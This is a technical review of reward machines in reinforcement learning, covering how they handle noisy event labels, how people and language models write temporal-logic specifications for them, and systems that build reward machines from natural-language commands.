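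Shehab and colleagues found a case in which even the states are ambiguous. A robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. The true machine has four states, two of them final. In one final state, the robot has succeeded and receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. In the other, it has passed through d, received 0.2 once and can receive no further reward. The robot's actions no longer matter in either state, so the expert acts at random in both. The solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit this behaviour. When limited to three states, it found only one, apart from renaming, but that machine has to use the same state for success and failure, so choosing the smallest machine removed the distinction that someone checking for safety would look for first.

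If some labels are wrong, there may be no machine that fits the data, and according to *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the search may produce an arbitrarily large machine.

### Whether a person can check the result

Krug and Neider argue that guards make a learned machine easier to interpret, and Xu and colleagues similarly argue that automata are easier to interpret than neural networks. None of these experiments tested whether people can read the machines. The researchers compared the learned machine with the true one, which a user who doesn't know the true machine can't do.

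Most of the machines in the examples have only three or four states, but even a small machine can have an error that training doesn't reveal. On the grid, one of the machines that Krug and Neider's method learned had one state fewer than the true machine. It stays in the same state after giving the reward of 10 instead of moving to a final state, so it would give 10 again at every further step on the starting square. This made no difference in training because the episode ended there. If somebody reused the machine for a robot that keeps running, the robot could return to the starting square once, stay there and collect 10 at every step.

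A diagram of the learned machine also doesn't show which transitions are based on evidence. When the traces don't cover some label in some state, the merging method that Xu and colleagues use sends the machine to an extra state with an arbitrary reward. Krug and Neider's program instead stays in the same state and gives a reward of 0. The program has the traces, so it could mark the transitions that no run has used.

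Checking a single rule is easier than checking the whole machine. A designer who can't write the full machine may still know that the agent should get no reward before it has fetched coffee. A program can test a learned machine against this rule by following every path from the initial state that doesn't include fetching coffee. In the example with three traces, this test rejects the machine that gives reward for two office visits, without requiring a fourth run.

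## Experiments with wrong or uncertain event labels

In almost all experiments so far, the simulator supplied correct labels. On a robot, a classifier or a vision-language model has to produce them, and some will be wrong. A reward machine does not correct these mistakes. If the labelling function returns "coffee" in an empty corridor, the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and the agent can then walk to the office without coffee and receive a reward of 1.

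Even rare labelling errors matter, because they can persist in the machine state. If the labelling function falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single false report in u₀ moves the machine to u₁, and no transition leads back. Counterfactual experience can multiply the effect of an error during training, because CRM uses each label in updates for every machine state. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) warn in *DeepDFA* that counterfactual experience may harm learning unless the labels are certain to be correct.

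### A probability for each machine state

Instead of committing to one machine state, a program can keep a probability for each of them, called a belief. It first works out how likely the event is, given what the detector reported. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of getting coffee on some step. The detector reports coffee 90% of the time when the agent really gets it and 2% of the time when it doesn't. After one detection, the probability that the agent has coffee is

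0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

If the machine was certainly in u₀ before, the program now assigns probability 0.70 to u₁ and 0.30 to u₀. Without a detection, it would have assigned only about 0.005 to u₁.

In general, if b(u) is the old belief in machine state u and P(σ) is the probability of label σ at this step, the new belief in u′ is

b′(u′) = sum of b(u) P(σ) over all u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

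The policy receives these probabilities instead of a single machine state, so it can learn to go back to the coffee machine when the probability of u₁ is low.

A detection of a rare event is weaker evidence than the sensor's accuracy suggests. In an example from Parac and colleagues, two of the office's 108 squares have coffee machines, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. After one detection, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is still only 0.65, because false alarms can come from 106 squares and correct detections from only two.

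The update also wrongly treats repeated readings of one square as separate chances of having found coffee, although the square either has a coffee machine or doesn't. If the agent stays on the same square and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, because the formula counts three chances, each with probability 0.65. Repeated readings might be good evidence about the square, but the formula doesn't use them that way.

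### Three ways to track progress

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods. Naive tracking treats the detector's best guess as true and keeps a single machine state. Independent updating uses the formula above. The third method uses a model that takes in the whole history and predicts the machine state directly, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same thing are correlated.

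They tested the methods in four simulated environments, with eight runs each. In all but the simplest, the detectors were neural networks that had first learned from 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. The agents received the true reward during training but never saw the true labels. In three of the environments, the methods led to clearly different behaviour:

| Environment | Naive tracking | Independent updating | History-based model |
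|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up worthless pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs in the same places repeatedly | Digs in several places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

The mining robot has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Naive tracking treats one pyrite cell as certain gold because its estimated chance of being gold is 0.6. Independent updating calculates the probability that the robot has gold as 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs in a cell with an estimated chance of 0.3. This probability rises to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten, although the real chance stays at 0.3.

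In the traffic environment, the agent's only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is usually not red, so naive tracking records no violation. In the kitchen, each of three chores has a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent can't tell until it goes in. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new one-third chance that a given chore is done, so after ten steps it puts the probability at 98%.

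In all four environments, the history-based model performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. A learner with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Li and colleagues also prove that, when the agent sees only part of the environment, the two simpler methods can go wrong even with the best possible detector. Naive tracking can't represent uncertainty, and independent updating can't reverse an earlier step when later evidence contradicts it, such as when the robot looks into the cup and finds it empty.

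The history-based model needs training examples labeled with the true machine state, and it works only for the machine it was trained on. Li and colleagues point out that some transitions may be too rare to provide enough examples. In many tasks, the transition to "failed" would be one of these rare transitions.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

When some labels are wrong, an agent that learns the machine shouldn't insist on fitting every trace. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, lets the machine contradict some traces at a price:

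1. For each run, draw ten possible label sequences from the detector's probabilities.
2. Search for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is its own length plus a penalty for each sequence it classifies wrongly as a success, a failure or an unfinished run.
3. Train a policy on the belief over this machine's states.
4. After each run, compare the final belief with the actual outcome. When the average mismatch grows too large, search again, and if a better machine turns up, restart the policy.

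The event labels may be wrong, but the method assumes that the agent always finds out correctly whether a run succeeded or failed, for example from a human supervisor.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on random office maps. The probability that a reported event was real was 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy, agents often did as well as those given a correct hand-written machine, in a similar number of episodes. They did worse at 0.5 on the coffee-and-mail task, and at both 0.8 and 0.5 on visiting A, B, C and D in order. When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, training at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical value was about 0.75.

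The 2026 version replaces the value table with a neural network, so it also works in the water world, where the agent touches coloured balls. Parac and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that learns a reward machine but assumes its labels are correct, and with a recurrent network without one. Only the sensors for the first events were noisy, and reported events were real 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

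| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that trusts its labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Not reliable |
| Coffee and mail | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Failed |
| A, B, C, D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Red, green, blue in order | Solved at every level | Good only without noise | Much slower |
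| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at every level | Worse with noise | Solved, but slower |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | Failed |

The last row, where the older method fails without noise, is probably not a fair test of that method. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their own training set-up, which gave the search so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

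Prob-IRM usually performed almost as well as an agent with a hand-written reward machine, but took longer to reach that level. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM performed better than that agent. With the hand-written machine, small probabilities of "coffee" and "office" built up over a run until the belief in success was high enough to end the run early. The learned machine slowed this build-up.

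When labels were right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, somewhat worse on four and much worse on five. As sequences get longer, the learner less often sees a successful run without a false label.

A simpler approach is to treat an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. When reports were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every report, so the agent learned nothing. A designer who doesn't know the detector's accuracy can't tell whether a threshold is above or below it.

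If the machine is allowed to contradict some traces, the search can treat a rare event as a sensor error. In one example, the agent can finish by visiting either A or B. After one visit to each, adding a transition for B would carry a penalty of 6, while ignoring the visit carries a penalty of 5, so the search leaves B out. It could leave out a rare kind of failure for the same reason. Parac and colleagues give successes, failures and unfinished runs equal total weight, which keeps the search from ignoring failures as a group, but it could still ignore one rare kind of failure among many common ones.

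### Learning what the labels look like

In another line of work, the agent knows the reward machine but has to learn what its propositions look like. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) defines a machine in which the labels, transitions and rewards can all have probabilities, and *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) builds on it. In DeepDFA, a newer version, each label has a matrix T that lists the probability of moving from any machine state to any other. With the belief written as a row of numbers b, the update becomes

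b′ = sum over labels σ of P(σ) × b T(σ)

For an ordinary machine, each row of T has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Because the update uses only multiplication and addition, a training program can trace an error in the predicted reward back to the image classifier. If the agent earns a reward that the program didn't predict, training adjusts the classifier so that it is more likely to label the recent observations as the events that would have earned that reward.

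Umili and colleagues tested this on a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. They ran each method ten times per configuration. When the reward rose with each stage of the task, their agents did better than recurrent networks and nearly matched agents with correct labels, especially when they saw coordinates. When the reward came only at the end, every method did worse. On tasks with forbidden squares, both their agents and those with correct labels finished with scores of about 0 out of 100. They had learned to avoid the forbidden squares but not to finish the task.

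Reward alone may not determine the labels. In one task, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava square in any order. A reward at the end shows that the last square was one of the three, but not which. Rewarding each stage doesn't fully solve this, because a classifier that consistently swaps the pickaxe and the door would still predict every reward correctly. The swap is harmless here, but it would matter if somebody reused the classifier for a task that involves only the door.

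### Can an agent earn reward from false labels?

This can happen only if the reward is computed from the detector's labels. Li and colleagues trained their agents on the true reward, so the robot that delivered pyrite received no reward for it. The traffic experiment nevertheless shows how the problem could arise. The agent that reversed through red lights still received the true penalty, but its tracking recorded no violation. If the designer had computed the reward from that record, reversing would have been a shortcut without a penalty.

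Prob-IRM computes its training reward from uncertain labels. At each step, the reward is the increase in the belief in success minus the increase in the belief in failure. In the example with the 99% sensor, an agent that goes to the office after one coffee reading would receive about 0.65 on arrival, assuming that the office label is certain. After three coffee readings on the same square, it would receive about 0.96. These rewards would be the same even if the coffee readings were wrong.

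Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings inflate the belief, but they saw little practical effect and report no agents that learned to linger. The early endings with three noisy sensors are closer to unearned reward, since under this rule the agent is rewarded for the rising belief in success even if it has delivered nothing. But the belief built up as a side effect of long runs, and the paper treats it as an obstacle to learning, not as something the agents sought. None of these experiments shows an agent that learned to cause false labels because they brought reward.

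### Synthetic noise and real detectors

In most of the Prob-IRM tests, the simulator added label errors at a fixed rate, so researchers can change the amount of noise while keeping everything else the same, and compare each label with the truth. The results are good evidence that trusting noisy labels makes learning fail and that a method such as Prob-IRM can cope with more noise.

However, the noise levels are milder than they sound. On a map with two coffee squares out of 108, a sensor whose coffee reports are right 80% of the time errs on only about one step in 213. A sensor that errs on 1% of steps, as in the 63% calculation, would be noisier than any in the 2026 experiments.

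Real errors also tend to cluster. A detector might have a false-positive rate of 1% because it always mistakes one square in 100 for a coffee machine. An agent that never visits that square gets no false reports, while an agent that stays there gets one at every step. The average rate is the same as with independent errors, but it no longer predicts how often a particular policy will get false reports.

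The agent's behaviour therefore affects which errors occur. In Li and colleagues' fourth environment, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the detector is least certain when the car is barely close enough to count as touching it. Trained agents could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. All three tracking methods led to good policies there, although the two simpler ones tracked the machine state poorly on random runs. In the traffic environment, naive tracking instead led the agent to reverse, which hid the light from its camera. Li and colleagues kept retraining the traffic and kitchen detectors on the agents' own experience, so a lack of relevant data doesn't explain the failures in those environments.

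Parac and colleagues also tried sensors with less regular errors, using simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and misses, averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, the one label that the safety condition depends on. Neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-written machine reached full performance with these sensors, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

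Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA on real surveillance video of actors walking around, meeting and moving together. Given hand-marked boxes around the people, the program had to recognise what each person was doing and use a three-state automaton to work out what the pair was doing. Its best average F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best network without an automaton, but its average fell to 0.53 at another learning rate. There were only three test videos. Because no agent was acting on the labels, the test couldn't reveal errors caused by an agent's own behaviour.

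## Tests of people and language models as writers of specifications

Even with perfect labels, an agent learns the wrong task if its formula or reward machine describes the wrong task. Measuring how often people write specifications that match what they mean requires surveys and user studies. Language models can now turn English sentences into formulas, so researchers test them too.

### People reading and writing formulas

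The study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began with a talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL and an audience that knew some LTL didn't notice. The researchers ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered each other's questions, which gave the researchers a list of likely mistakes. In the later rounds, participants translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into LTL, and decided whether a given sequence of steps satisfied a formula. The propositions were simple, such as whether a red light is on.

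In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed five more groups. Three of these groups answered questions about both ordinary LTL and the variant for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
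| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| *Follow-up* | | |
| 22 students on a course about LTL for finite runs | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on this logic | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students who had only read a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same engineering course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

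The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes in writing formulas than in reading them, and even specialists got about three in ten wrong. The sentences were only one line long, but the participants had no software to test what their formulas meant, and some of the symposium researchers were in a hurry.

In the first study, the most common writing error was a missing G ("always"). In the coffee task, ¬decoration without the G forbids breaking a decoration at the first step only, so a designer who omits it loses almost all of the safety condition. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, misread "until", believing that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. On that reading, an agent that wanders forever without reaching the office or breaking a decoration would satisfy ¬decoration U office.

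X ("next") requires another step to exist, so it is always false at the last step of a finite run. The formula G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red)) requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. Each red step therefore requires another two steps later, and no finite run in which the light comes on can satisfy the formula. Seven answers in the follow-up missed this. A reward machine compiled from this formula would reward the agent only for keeping the light off.

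### A mistake that experts make

Suppose the intended condition is that the red light is on exactly once. In the follow-up, 14 people wrote

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

and some of them were researchers at the symposium. A correct formula is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

which has the same form as the one for the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. To separate the two, take a run in which the light is on at steps 1 and 3 and off at all others.

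| Step | Light | Is "red ∧ X G ¬red" true? | Is "¬red" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | no, because the light comes on again | no |
| 2 | off | no | yes |
| 3 | on | yes | no |
| 4 and later | off | no | yes |

The first formula only requires a "yes" somewhere in the third column, so step 3 satisfies it. The second also requires a "yes" in the fourth column at every earlier step, so it fails because step 1 has a "no". The people who wrote the first formula seem to have read F as "the first time that", but it means "at some time".

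A car trained on the mistaken version could stop for petrol five times, never stop for it again and still receive the full reward. The training records would show only successes, because the reward comes from the same mistaken formula.

### Judging whether a specification is safe

Someone who approves a specification has to decide whether every run that satisfies it is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave this task to 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic. They had to say whether the constraints guaranteed a win for the blue team, allowed it to lose, or could not be met.

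On average, the participants got 45% right. Half of the cases guaranteed a win, so approving everything would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to approve, and wrongly approving is the more dangerous error in a safety check. They were mostly right about specifications that guaranteed a win and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues showed participants the constraints as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants liked the English text best, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu told MIT News that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

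Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Their own study didn't include reward machines. The closest format they tested, decision trees, gave no advantage, so drawing a specification as a diagram may not make it easy to check.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are better at judging if a specification is valid when they have to produce examples. In the reach-avoid task, the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Some of the 55 participants only looked at the specification. Others first had to steer the agent through example runs, either three winning runs to call the specification valid or one losing run to call it invalid. For some of the participants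 who steered the agent, a program rejected runs that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest benefit. When nobody checked the examples, 34% of them broke the specification.

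The rule about examples may have misled people. Three winning runs don't show that a specification is valid, because a single losing run is enough to make it invalid. People who approved an invalid specification were more likely than the others to have produced runs that satisfied it. They had probably found their three winning runs and stopped looking. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught, then checked whether the specification would let it.

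### From a sentence to a formula

Many people who want to give a robot a task will never learn temporal logic, so researchers have built programs that translate for them. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into steps. For the request "get coffee, then go to the office, and never break a decoration", they would be as follows:

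1. Find the phrases that describe propositions and replace them with placeholders: "prop_1, then prop_2, and never prop_3".
2. Translate the logic: F (prop_1 ∧ F prop_2) ∧ G ¬prop_3.
3. Match each placeholder to a proposition that the system knows, here "coffee", "office" and "decoration".
4. Check the result, for example against runs that should satisfy or violate it.

Matching the propositions is harder when people use their own words. In one of the paper's warehouse examples, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). The word "avoid" is also difficult because it usually signals G ¬ but can also name an action in the paper's search-and-rescue setting.

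A parser rejects formulas that break the grammar, and *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts small language models to grammatical output. It also gives the model similar examples, and combining the restriction with the examples tended to give the largest gains in correct meaning. A grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning, as the "exactly once" example shows.

### What counts as a correct translation

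The simplest test is exact match, which compares the program's formula with a reference formula symbol by symbol. It marks ¬F decoration as wrong if the reference is G ¬decoration, although both mean that no decoration ever breaks. Giving credit for each correct symbol can give a wrong formula a high score. If a program writes G (coffee ∧ F office) instead of F (coffee ∧ F office), six of the seven symbols are right, counting brackets, but the formula requires the agent to get coffee at every step.

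Logical equivalence is a better test. A program checks whether any run satisfies one formula but not the other, so different ways of writing the same condition pass. The test may be stricter than a user needs, because it treats two formulas as different even if they disagree only on runs that can't happen in the environment. It also rejects a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence if the reference uses another one. *LTLGuard* reports that one requirement in its test data isn't comprehensible English, and no version of the system reproduced the reference formula for it.

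Testing a formula on example runs is easier but less thorough. English and colleagues supply one satisfying and one violating run for each formula. For "exactly once", these could be a run in which the light comes on once and one in which it never does, and the mistaken formula classifies both correctly.

Task success measures whether the robot does what the user wanted, which is what ultimately matters. But the robot can also succeed with a formula that leaves out the decorations if none are on its route. A failure may come from the learning algorithm rather than the translation.

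### How well language models translate

English and colleagues describe two systems from 2023. In NL2TL, GPT-3.5 replaces the propositions with placeholders, and a smaller trained model translates the rest. nl2spec assumes that the propositions are already identified, and lets the user inspect and correct the translation. Studies from this period often reported exact-match scores above 90%, but mostly for formulas with placeholders or for propositions fixed in advance.

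*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested older systems on more complicated requirements, where the program also had to choose the right propositions. NL2TL produced a formula logically equivalent to the correct one in 6.8% of cases. Lang2LTL, which was designed for robot navigation, scored 2.1% because it could produce only simple sequences of goals. GPT-4o scored 14.7% with five examples in the prompt, although 78.2% of its formulas were grammatical. The language models mostly failed by using the wrong proposition names or inventing new ones. The paper's own system scored 27.8%.

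Newer models do much better when they only have to translate the logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 random formulas and rewrote many of them in an equivalent form. They used fixed rules to turn each version into an English sentence and three language models to reword it, which gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The table shows the share of translations that were logically equivalent to the correct formula when the prompt included a few examples. The last column uses formulas from the benchmark of English and colleagues.

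| Model | 5,900 pairs | 42 older formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% | 69% |

Each formula accounts for 2.4 percentage points in the last column, so the top three models differ by one formula there. Stronger models have come out since.

Complicated logic caused more errors than long sentences. When the smallest automaton for a formula was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a correct translation fell by about 56%, with the other measures of complexity held equal. The same increase in sentence length lowered the odds by only about 9%. This is encouraging for everyday tasks such as "get coffee, then go to the office", which needs a much smaller automaton than most random formulas with dozens of symbols.

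Some of the apparent errors came from the test. Bayat and colleagues inspected the reworded sentences that every model had failed on and corrected those that had lost the original meaning. They changed 29.3% of all the reworded sentences, and the average score rose by 9 to 11 points. They didn't check the sentences that at least one model had got right, so the corrections could only raise the scores.

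A more realistic test used instructions to a simulated vehicle about coloured regions on a map, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 48% of them right. Bayat and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra work of matching words to propositions and actions. A language model had reworded these instructions too, so some may also have lost their meaning.

The last stage of the system builds a controller that provably satisfies the formula. It found a controller for 97% of the correct translations that the software supported, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. A controller built from an incorrect translation would also satisfy its formula, so satisfying the formula does not show that the translation is correct.

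### Checks for a user who can't read LTL

Before building a controller, Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and asks the user to confirm the translation. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based version. This precaution is sensible because a model that has seen the original request might describe the request instead of the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) relies on the language model itself to explain each formula.

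Literal translations can be hard to understand. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, give an example from their own software, which turns F (n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Users can also miss a mistake when the translation is clear. The wrong formula for "exactly once" might be translated as "eventually the red light is on, and from the next step on it is always off", which many users would approve. The best evidence on this check is discouraging, since the participants in Siu and colleagues' study judged English text no more accurately than formulas. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user confirmation to future work.

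Users can avoid the problem of wording a specification by judging example runs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that learns a formula by asking the user to accept or reject runs. In its example, the user accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The rejection rules out F (pickup ∧ F deliver), which accepts both runs because "eventually" includes the present step. F (pickup ∧ X F deliver) fits both answers, which a user could give without knowing any logic.

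The example uses a simulated teacher, so it doesn't show how often real users would answer correctly. In Greenman and colleagues' follow-up, participants who had studied this logic misjudged 2 to 8% of runs, a much lower error rate than when they wrote formulas. But they were checking runs against a given formula, not against their own wishes. Hurley and colleagues' participants gained little from examples, but they had to find the examples themselves. A program that has two candidate formulas can instead search for a run that satisfies one but not the other. Prasad and colleagues' tutor gives such a run as feedback to a learner who picks the wrong formula. If neither candidate is what the user meant, though, the user's answer only shows which of the two matches their intent on that run.

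Users can also watch the agent in a simulator, but a well-trained agent may behave correctly under a wrong formula. The car trained on the mistaken version of "exactly once" gains nothing from a second stop, so it may stop once in every simulated run. To test for a missing rule about decorations, the designer can put a decoration on the shortest route and check whether the agent walks around it.

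## Experiments that train agents from a sentence through a reward machine

An agent needs more than a correct translation to do what a sentence asks. Given "get coffee, then go to the office, and never break a decoration", a language model has to choose the propositions and build a reward machine. Software then has to detect from the agent's observations when "coffee" is true, and a learning algorithm has to find a policy that earns the machine's reward. Some experiments test all these steps, and others test only some of them.

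*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione et al., 2024) uses a language model to help the agent learn a reward machine from experience more quickly. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025) has a language model write both the machine and the code that labels each step. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen et al., 2025) trains a network on annotated examples to produce the labels. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) gets the labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

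| System | Machine | Labels | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues | A program learns it, guided by an automaton from GPT-3.5 | Correct labels, supplied in advance | The environment's own reward, which corrects the machine |
| ARM-FM | GPT-4o, with human corrections on some tasks | Code by GPT-4o that reads the simulator's internal data | The environment's reward plus the machine's |
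| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | The researchers | A network trained on labelled runs | The machine's, based on predicted labels |
| RM-VLM | The researchers, with generation tested separately | A vision-language model | The machine's, based on uncertain labels |

Only ARM-FM trained its agents directly on machines that a language model had written.

### From a sentence to a machine

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested how well a language model, Gemma 4 31B, generates reward machines from 12 short commands in three simulated worlds, with ten attempts per command. The model first proposed a shared set of propositions for all the commands in a world, and in every attempt these covered everything the tasks required. It then built a machine for each command. Of the 120 machines, 114 were trace-equivalent to a reference machine written by an expert, meaning that the same shortest label sequences, up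 to 15 steps long, lead to success in both. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied to the same label. A program can detect such errors before training and request another machine.

When asked to write a single machine for the whole task, the model failed all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks whose parts can be done in any order. It succeeded every time when it could write a small machine for each independent part and let a program combine them. For "open both the drawer and the window", the program works out the possible orders.

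Li and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-4o and o3, giving each model five attempts at each of four grid tasks. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed every attempt at the fourth, which needs ten states and 18 transitions. Each machine it produced for that task had one wrong transition, which changed the reward. Both studies report much higher accuracy than the tests of translation into LTL, but their tasks were simpler than most of the formulas in those tests.

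In ARM-FM, a second copy of the language model criticises each draft of the reward machine, and a person can intervene, as happened in three of seven environments. In one, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its target, so a person rescaled them.

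Creus Castanyer and colleagues also print their machines, and one contains an obvious error. The task is to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, and the machine advances by one state for each. But its reward list assigns all four rewards to the transition from u₀ to u₁. As printed, the machine would give 0.25 for wood and nothing for the rest. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the program that ran presumably differed from the printed one. Checking that every reward belongs to an existing transition would catch the mistake.

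Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues make errors like this less harmful by using the language model's output only as advice. In their traffic example, they prompt GPT-3.5 to act as an expert on American road rules and explain how to turn right at an intersection. Further prompts turn the explanation into an automaton that separates label sequences that might earn a reward from those that can't. A program then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits the agent's experience, as JIRP does, but skips machines that reward any sequence the automaton excludes.

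This can save the agent some exploration. In the earlier example with three runs of the coffee task, two machines fitted the data, and one rewarded two office visits without coffee. An automaton that accepts only sequences with coffee before the office would rule out that machine without a fourth run. If the agent does earn a reward for an excluded sequence, the program sends the sequence back to the language model and asks for a new automaton. After a fixed number of attempts, it continues without one. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report 30% faster convergence in two case studies. Their method requires an environment that already gives the correct reward, so someone must program the task before the language model can help.

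### Deciding which propositions are true

The code in ARM-FM takes its labels directly from the simulator. Its function for "has key" looks up the variable that records what the agent is carrying. This avoids perception errors, but a physical robot has no such variable for most objects in a room.

The code can also be wrong. One printed function should return true when the agent has entered the goal room, but it only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. A comment in the code labels this an "example check". ARM-FM adds the environment's own reward to the machine's, so the agent still gets a correct signal for finishing the task. Without that signal, training would not reveal the error.

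Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs no access to the simulator's variables once it has its labelled examples. For an 8 by 8 grid with coloured shapes, Li and colleagues collected 5,000 runs of random behaviour. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, they steered the arm by hand through 350 runs. A hand-written function gave every step in these runs a correct label, and a network learned from these examples to label new steps. On a real robot, people might have to supply the labels.

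RM-VLM replaces most of this labelling with questions such as "Is the drawer open?", which the vision-language model answers from images. A smaller network then learns from the answers and does the labelling while the agent acts. The designer still has to describe the scene and its physical rules in words, and needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often the answers are wrong.

The answers were 99.6% correct on the grid, but only 85.7% correct for a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The model recognised the locks and the position of the cube well. For "the window is fully open", it was right on 59.0% of images. The window was fully open in 36.1% of them, so always answering "no" would have scored 63.9%.

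### Training on the machine's reward

A machine that gives rewards only for completed stages may not help a robot that never completes one by chance. Ground-Compose-Reinforce therefore also learns to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. In the coffee task, the estimated value of a square s in u₀ is roughly

V(s, u₀) ≈ V_coffee(s) × ( r + γ v(u₁) )

where V_coffee(s) is higher the sooner the agent can get coffee, r is the reward for getting it and v(u₁) is the value of the next machine state. Take r = 0, γ = 0.9 and v(u₁) = 0.9. If V_coffee is 0.81 two steps from the coffee machine and 0.9 one step away, the estimate rises from 0.66 to 0.73 as the agent moves closer. Reward shaping turns this rise into an immediate reward. A potential that depends only on the machine state would stay the same until the agent had the coffee.

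When a transition requires two propositions at once, the method uses the smaller of their estimates. This can be too optimistic. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle seems close to "red and triangle", even if the only red triangle is at the far end of the grid.

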